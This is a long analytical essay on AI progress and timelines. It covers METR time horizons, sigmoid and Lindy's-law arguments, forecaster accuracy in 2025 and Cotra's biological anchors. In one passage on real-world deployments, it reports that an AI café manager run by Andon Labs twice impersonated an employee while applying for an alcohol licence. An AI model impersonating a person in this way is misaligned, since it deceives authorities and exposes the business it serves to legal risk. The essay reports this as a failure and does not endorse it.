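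Within about a year of Marcus's essay, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The new models still made things up, so Marcus was right that fluency and reliability are different. But users did not see diminishing returns. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, a claim that a year of rapid progress could not refute. The essay also opened with a failed prediction of fast progress. In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote that six years later AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

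Late in 2024, journalists reported that larger pretraining runs were giving developers smaller gains than they had hoped. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Many people inferred that AI as a whole was plateauing, and Newman's essay describes critics who saw little gain in core intelligence since GPT-4. By then OpenAI had already released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, which improved through a different kind of training. Wiblin cites an index of about 40 benchmarks on which progress has been two to three times faster since o1, though he notes that other analyses of the data show less acceleration.

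The reports may still have been right about pretraining. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably did not use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, which suggests that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. The mistake was to treat pretraining as the only source of progress. Pretraining also still produced gains. In 2026 Anthropic trained Mythos, which was reportedly about five times as large as the company's previous generation of models, and by its own index made six months' worth of progress in three months.

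GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the next supposed stall. Wiblin says the public saw it as a flop even though it was exactly on the existing trend. According to 80,000 Hours, people had expected a leap partly because the first reasoning models had made short timelines fashionable the previous winter. By October the programmer Andrej Karpathy was calling AI agents "slop" and saying they would take a decade to work properly. In December, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The main cause of the reversal was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which could finish substantial programming projects on its own. Wiblin knows of no breakthrough in continual learning or world models that would explain the improvement. As far as he can tell, more data and compute made errors rare enough for the model to complete long tasks.

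In all three cases, people correctly observed something about one method or model, then drew a conclusion about the whole field that proved wrong the following year. Laplace's rule would give the next such claim a one-in-five chance of being right. I wouldn't rely on that number, because these cases are famous partly because the claims were wrong, and progress does sometimes stall. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of simple neural networks in 1969, enthusiasm for the approach cooled for more than a decade.

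### The distance that tests miss

The best surviving version of Argument B is that, although progress is fast on everything researchers can measure, the remaining distance to transformative AI is unknown, and measured abilities make it look shorter than it is.

Wiblin's comparison of tidy and messy work is good evidence for this. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-defined professional tasks, graders in mid-2026 preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, although the graders were AI systems. AA-Briefcase, a newer test, gives models about a month of work with thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands. The same model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. A model can therefore seem close to or far from matching professionals, depending on how much of a job the test includes.

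The company Andon Labs put AI in charge of real businesses. In Stockholm, its AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband for a café. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them, and twice impersonated an employee while applying for an alcohol licence. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone prove little, but a competent manager would not have made those mistakes.

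Patel draws a similar conclusion from how developers train their models. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) points out that developers pay for special training environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a spreadsheet. This would be a waste of money if models were about to learn on the job as people do. The spending could also make sense if developers just want a useful product in the meantime, so it is only moderate evidence that such learning is far off.

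Suppose that tests cover half of the abilities needed for transformative AI, and that AI has come 90% of the way on those and 10% on the others. Average progress is 90% on the tested abilities but only 50% across all of them. If the tested half gains ten percentage points a year and the untested half gains five, AI will complete the tested half in one year and the untested half in eighteen. These invented figures show how benchmark scores could rise rapidly while transformative AI remained many years away.

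But the argument doesn't establish a long wait. If the pace on the untested half doubles every five years, the eighteen years become nine. Models are also improving at messy work. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, the best results rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year. The test's designers think a good human player would make over $60,000. Wiblin says nobody can tell whether the gap between messy and tidy work is widening or narrowing, because the two have no common scale. Transformative AI may also not require some of the missing abilities.

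Both sides have named results that would change their minds. Besiroglu said he would update substantially if an AI could download a newly released commercial game with no online guides and play it to the end. GPT-6 Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is a step in that direction, but those games are much smaller and simpler. Wiblin is waiting for an AI-run shop to make a profit in competition with human managers. Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco was down from $94,000 to $64,000 after about three months, mostly because of rent.

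## What benchmark trends say about the pace

The argument from slow progress lacks an agreed unit of progress. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has offered the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. This measure has no maximum, so METR can put models from 2019 and 2026 on the same chart. Task length rises exponentially on that chart, and people often cite the trend against the premise that AI progress is slow.

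### How METR derives a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and times them. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. A model then attempts each task six times, and software decides whether each attempt succeeded. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

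chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's *time horizon*, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and b is 1, it has a 67% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 33% chance on a two-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only when the task is cut to 15 minutes, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

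METR (2026), which shares a main author with the original study, complains that many people overstate the precision of these measurements and misread what they mean. A two-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. It usually finishes those tasks several times faster than a person would. The odds also vary from task to task. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

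The people METR times also start with no background on the project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, while someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### Three doubling times

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
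| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, the horizon grew more than 70-fold in under three years. The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts:

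| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper even though the models had not changed. Press reports, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), now often give a doubling time of four months.

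These differences matter a lot for forecasts. A 16-hour horizon has to double 3.4 times, or log₂(167/16), to reach a work-month of about 167 hours, and 7.0 times to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours.

| From 16 hours to | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| A work-year | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |

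The calculation starts from 16 hours because METR calls measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has few that the latest models cannot do. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Shorter tasks had been scarce too. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, noted that only 14 tasks in the older set took between one and four hours, the range that leading models crossed that year. If the true starting point is 8 or 32 hours instead of 16, every date in the table moves by one doubling time, which is three to seven months.

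### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the choice of scale

Epoch AI tracks progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that the index uses item-response theory, a family of methods for scoring exams. These methods estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. The index can draw on far more benchmarks than METR's chart, but a point on it has no meaning outside the index.

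The index has risen in a roughly straight line while time horizons have risen exponentially, and both can be true of the same models. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, if the index gains 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times and so grows eightfold each year.

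The next table shows a hypothetical series of models whose horizon doubles every four months, assuming five index points per doubling and the simple curve with b = 1.

| Month | 50% horizon | Index points gained | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 6% |
| 8 | 1 hour | 10 | 20% |
| 16 | 4 hours | 20 | 50% |
| 24 | 16 hours | 30 | 80% |
| 32 | 64 hours | 40 | 94% |

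Growth looks explosive in the horizon column and steady in the index column. The success rate looks like that of a technology reaching its limits, since it gains 30 points in one eight-month period and only 14 in the next. Someone who saw only the success rates might report a plateau at month 32, even though the pace had not changed and the test had less room left for improvement.

Which scale matters for transformative AI depends on how economic effects vary with ability. A straight line on the index means exponential growth in value if a model's value is proportional to the length of the tasks it can do, but only linear growth if each doubling of task length adds the same value. We can't tell which is true from METR's or Epoch's data, because both measure performance on tests.

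The trend may also have become steeper, at least at Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index. METR examined that version for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast.

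### Fitting a sigmoid

The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so a trend that looks exponential today could still flatten soon. METR decided against fitting a sigmoid because it saw no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one anyway. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, used 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, and the formula

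h = γ/(1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂)),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. A sigmoid has reached half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's old tasks, the leading models from around that date had horizons of 94 minutes (o3) and 109 minutes (Grok 4), so the fitted ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes.

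Their second model offers a reason why growth might end. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" covers pretraining and ordinary later training. "Reasoning" is zero for models without reasoning training. Each follows its own sigmoid over time. As a hypothetical example, if base ability levelled off at a horizon of 10 minutes and reasoning could multiply it by at most 30, the horizon could not exceed five hours without a third technology. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress in base models began to slow soon after the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning kept the overall trend going.

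Ge and colleagues also proved a general result about k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced. While all k are in their early stage, their product grows as e^(kx), where x is time. Each technology nearly stops contributing after its inflection point, so the growth rate drops by one. With three technologies, the rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then to zero. Growth from a fixed set of technologies therefore slows in stages. To keep the rate constant, researchers have to introduce a new technology about as often as an old one levels off.

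Ge and colleagues compared the fits by their mean squared error:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Product model with sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Product model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Product model with exponentials | 2,875 |

This comparison is weak evidence for the sigmoid. The errors are measured in the horizon itself, not its logarithm, so the longest horizons dominate. An error of 20% on GPT-4's old estimate of 5.4 minutes adds about 1 to the sum of squares, while the same error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 1,200. The single sigmoid was also chosen to minimise exactly this error, whereas METR's exponential minimises error in the logarithm.

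The product model with exponentials, in the last row, scored more than eight times worse than METR's exponential, which scored 340. It could have matched that score, since it has the same form as METR's exponential when γ₂ is zero. It scored worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks but judged it by a different standard.

The data could not have settled the question anyway, because METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, wide enough to fit a sigmoid, a straight line or an exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison was not rigorous and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

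### What happened next

Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among their 15 models, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks, well above the sigmoid's ceiling of roughly 200. Its confidence interval was so wide that the high estimate could have been due to chance. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, is much harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. Naam gives its 80% horizon as four hours, whereas the sigmoid's ceiling implied that no model would reach even 50% reliability on tasks that long.

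METR's original exponential also predicted too little. At one doubling every 196 days, the frontier would have risen from 173 minutes in November 2025 to a little over five hours by May 2026. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the day it added Mythos Preview. The product model also predicted too little, because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 before flattening. The plateau it predicted after that has not appeared so far. According to Newsroom America, METR still found some abilities improving exponentially in its November 2026 update, though four months is a short time in which to test the prediction.

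The dates were wrong, but the idea that the trend depends on a succession of techniques doesn't rely on them. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports part of that idea. It tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out intermediate steps. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of only about three minutes, and horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019, much more slowly than on METR's chart. The tasks are different from METR's, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable, but step-by-step reasoning clearly accounts for a lot of METR's trend. The steady doubling counts against the other part of the product model, because it shows no sign that base ability levelled off in late 2024.

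Progress could also slow while a technique is still working. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. A developer that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without needing much more compute overall. Once the share reaches half, further large increases require more chips.

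Extending METR's trend line therefore partly means forecasting that researchers will keep inventing new methods. Sceptics can fairly object that nobody knows what the next one will be. But the trend has continued since 2019 through the introduction of instruction tuning and reasoning training, though neither was as big a change as deep learning itself.

### How long the trend will last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), his reply to the Pennsylvania forecast, Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but objects to the assumption that it will flatten just when someone happens to analyse it. He finds the same mistake in official forecasts of solar power. Someone who understands what drives a trend can forecast when it will end, but Alexander argues that anyone else should fall back on Lindy's law. If the trend began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026,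 and by Lindy's law the chance that it ends within another two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

At the seven-month doubling time, time horizons would take 24 months to grow from 16 hours to a work-month. The same formula gives the trend a 78% chance of lasting that long and a 42% chance of ending within five years, so Lindy's law doesn't guarantee that an exponential will continue for as long as many forecasts require.

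However, the trend's age and doubling time must come from the same trend. The 89-day doubling time describes a trend that began in 2024 and was only two years old in early 2026. Under Lindy's law, that trend has a 50% chance of ending within two years and a 71% chance of lasting the 10 months it would need to reach a work-month. Combining its fast doubling time with the longer trend's seven-year history overstates how long the fast growth is likely to last. Lindy's law also doesn't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down when it changes, and the longer trend sped up when it last changed, around 2024.

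Astral Codex Ten challenges sceptics to present a model of AI progress or accept Lindy's law. Ge and colleagues presented one, so the challenge is fairer when aimed at people who only say that all exponentials become sigmoids. Ge and colleagues' model does not estimate when the next technique will arrive, which they left to people who know the field.

### The October 2026 re-analysis

METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty depends on length. Using 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks, they found that difficulty for AI rose steadily with length over most of the range but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes.

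In that range, a small improvement in a model can produce a large jump in its horizon. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. To check their version, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their best estimates beat the standard method on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because they predicted better for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

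They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result does affect estimates of its recent pace. Leading models crossed the flat stretch mainly in 2024, so the 89-day doubling time, measured from that year, includes some easy doublings. As a rough check, counting only from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes nine months later, gives one doubling every 113 days, or every 130 days if the March correction reduced the later figure by the full 20%. Two models with wide intervals are weak evidence, but both figures are closer to four months than to three.

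Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model, much like the score in Epoch's index. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

The re-analysis also found that repeated attempts add little information. A model got the same result on every attempt for 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. More attempts are therefore a poor substitute for more tasks, and METR lacks long tasks in particular. Nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond the 30 hours or so that METR's tasks cover. If there is another flat stretch between a day and a week, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement, while a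 steep stretch could make them stall even as models kept getting better.

### How forecasters did in 2025

Trends are useful for forecasting only if people can extend them successfully. The AI Digest, which explains AI developments to a general audience, asked 421 people for predictions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Question | When the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
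|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
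| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 points too low on Cybench. Some had assumed the test was very hard rather than extrapolating from past scores, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might draw scrutiny.

Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the combined total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly half of the miss, in proportional terms. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

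The respondents, whom the AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, were not typical of the public. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and they predicted the survey's outcomes about as well as those who expected this later. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to show whose long-range view was better. People can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about what the scores mean, as Epoch AI says of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the short-timeline scenario *AI 2027*, and Erdil, who expects a wait of decades.

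### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a model has a 16-hour horizon in software, its horizon in some other occupation could easily be 100 times shorter, or about ten minutes. Closing that gap would take 6.6 doublings, which is 27 months if each doubling takes four months and 47 months if each takes seven. But METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined, so a short horizon in a field doesn't necessarily mean slow growth there.

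METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for more judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR's own researchers to use. Newsroom America reports that the staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

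AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own work, which are a better guide to real use than benchmarks. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's chart with Epoch's index gives task lengths 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of this gap arises because METR times paid outsiders, and an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than they do. A task that takes a company's researcher 16 minutes could therefore take an outsider more than two and a half hours. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a gap of about three- or fourfold.

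Naam also says that the gap is growing. The evidence in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more mixed. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two figures for each month, and treating the ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons are far below the measured range of task lengths. They suggest that agents are getting much better at long tasks but still fail at a persistent share of short ones.

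Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. A single average doesn't show which parts of a job still need a person, and those parts can delay the rest.

Revenue avoids some of these problems, since customers pay for AI they find useful, whether or not the tasks are messy. The AI Digest's forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI but still underestimated revenue. But revenue of $30.4 billion is about 0.15% of the $20 trillion Erdil uses as his threshold for automating remote work. If revenue kept growing 4.8-fold a year, it would reach that threshold in about four years. If its growth rate fell by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil assumes for Nvidia's AI revenue, it would take about 28 years.

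## What scaling says about the distance left

METR's and Epoch AI's charts show how fast AI is improving, but they can't show how far there is to go because neither includes a threshold for transformative AI. Some forecasters set that threshold by estimating how much effective compute would be enough to train a transformative system. They then project how quickly effective compute will grow to estimate the year when developers will have enough.

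### Cotra's biological anchors

Forecasters have long measured computers against the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy instead asked how much compute it would take to *train* something like a human brain with the algorithms of 2020.

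Epoch AI's summary of the report explains that "training" a brain could mean several things. Cotra therefore used six estimates, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What it counts | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
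| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% went to the possibility that all six were far too low.

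The "horizon" in the table is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, that is the length of the sentence, while for running a company it might be months. Longer horizons require more computation per training example, and Cotra considered the right horizon her largest source of uncertainty. This horizon differs from METR's time horizon.

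For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution for all the anchors spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford this much compute. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. Together, these trends would make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. She also assumed that prices would level off after falling a millionfold and that spending would not exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47%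 by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

### A new paradigm as a saving in compute

Cotra's report allowed for both steady algorithmic improvement and a chance of an algorithmic breakthrough that would reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model from "astronomically large" to a feasible amount.

In this framework, a paradigm shift is a sudden fall in the compute required. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a new approach that cut the requirement a thousandfold would save about seven and a half years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) considers the extreme case. A program could in principle master a task by brute-force search, so every insight that improves on such a search counts as a gain in efficiency. But the paper warns that such comparisons sometimes yield astronomical numbers with little meaning.

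The warning applies to Argument A. Someone who says language models can never become transformative AI is saying that no realistic amount of compute would be enough with today's methods. If that is right, a steady rate of improvement cannot help set a date, and the forecast depends entirely on the chance of a breakthrough. Cotra recognised part of this problem. She thought her model understated the chance of transformative AI in the later decades, because researchers would probably have found routes by then other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

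### What went wrong with the dates

Cotra's median soon looked too late, and by 2022 she had moved it up to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the error to underestimating how fast effective compute would grow. It uses John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson, who built on her method, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's data showed 10.7-fold growth.

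They were close on spending and the price of compute, but they left out the growing length of training runs and expected algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year, when the measured rate was 3-fold. The table shows how much each correction matters if AGI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of GPT-3, the leading model of 2020. The 2.8 in the table is the compute growth implied by their figures for spending and the price of compute.

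| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute | Time to grow 10¹²-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 years |
| 2.8-fold | 3-fold | 8.4-fold | 13 years |
| 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

Correcting only the algorithmic figure removes nine of the ten excess years. Counting from 2020, the original rate gives 2042 and the measured rate gives 2032. Cotra's median was 2052 because she assumed growth slower than 3.6-fold after 2025. The comparison in the retrospective therefore understates her error.

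Davidson's 2023 model also depends on an estimate of distance. His report for Open Philanthropy starts from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. His best guess was that AI able to do all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance in about seven years, and growth of 10.7-fold in about four. Astral Codex Ten reported at the time that Davidson expected it to take about three years, because in his model AI that can do part of the work speeds up the rest.

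Crox changed two things in Davidson's model. The new growth figures alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research, which cut the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Alexander therefore gives the growth rate too much credit in writing that putting Epoch's numbers into the model brings AGI forward to 2030. About half of the correction came from the new guess about the compute required, which is much harder to check than the growth of data centres.

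### The image-recognition figure

Cotra admitted that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI. They trained newer image-recognition networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the compute per image by the number of images it processed. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

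That is a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered it to about 1.3-fold for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody can yet measure the compute a transformative model needs and try to reduce it. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. The reasons were sensible, but the adjustment made the estimate worse. Without it, the 22 years in the table would have been 18.

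The choice of image recognition caused a larger error. Hernandez and Brown had also looked at machine translation, where the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, or 3.9-fold a year. With that figure, Cotra would have come within a few months of the 12 years that Epoch's data imply. Hernandez and Brown had also said that their 44-fold figure for image recognition might be a serious underestimate. Their method starts counting only once a system has reached a given level of performance, so it leaves out whatever first made that level feasible. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing design to match AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute.

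The translation figure, which would have corrected the forecast, compares an LSTM-based system with the transformer, so it reflects a paradigm shift, at least by the looser standards discussed earlier. Extending a rate like that into the future assumes that researchers will keep finding inventions of similar value. A sceptic who thinks such inventions are rare should use a lower rate, as Cotra did, though for different reasons.

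Alexander's explanation is that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that matching AlexNet had become easy. Hernandez and Brown's data don't show this pattern within image recognition. When they raised the standard from AlexNet to the 2015 network ResNet-50, the halving time was 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet. The halving times for images and language differed much more.

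Later estimates are closer to Epoch's:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time to grow 10¹²-fold, with compute growing 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 15 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Effect of a model's year on its performance, after allowing for compute | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 10) | 13 years |
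| Epoch's figure in the retrospective | Algorithmic progress in leading models | 3-fold | 12 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in METR's time horizon that compute does not explain | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) | 11 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, translation | Compute to match a 2014 system, over three years | 3.9-fold | 10 years |

The bracketed figures are 95% intervals, converted to yearly rates. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) covers the same field as the AlexNet study but fits a formula to many models instead of comparing the compute needed to reach one fixed score. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured ability at software tasks in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, so their figure includes gains from reasoning training, which studies of text prediction alone miss.

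The central estimates imply dates only about five years apart, but the intervals allow a much wider range. If algorithms improved 37-fold a year, the same growth would take less than six years. There may also be no single correct rate, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest inventions save more compute as training runs grow.

### Disputes over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. He distrusted the anchors and expected the calculation to become irrelevant once someone had a new idea that didn't amount to a steady gain in efficiency. He also argued that this would bring AI sooner, because if existing methods would not produce it until the 2050s, people would look hard for better ones in the meantime and probably find one. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* noted that he offered few numbers, which makes his forecast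 hard to score.

Alexander replies that no such idea has arrived. He sees only two breaks in the trends, one around 2010, when training runs began to grow faster, and one in 2024, when models began to compute for longer before answering. He thinks the second is too small to be what Yudkowsky had in mind. A critic on LessWrong counters that it is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky described. The critic writes that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another contributor defends Cotra, arguing that the extra computation raises the cost of every use, which limits how far developers can extend the technique.

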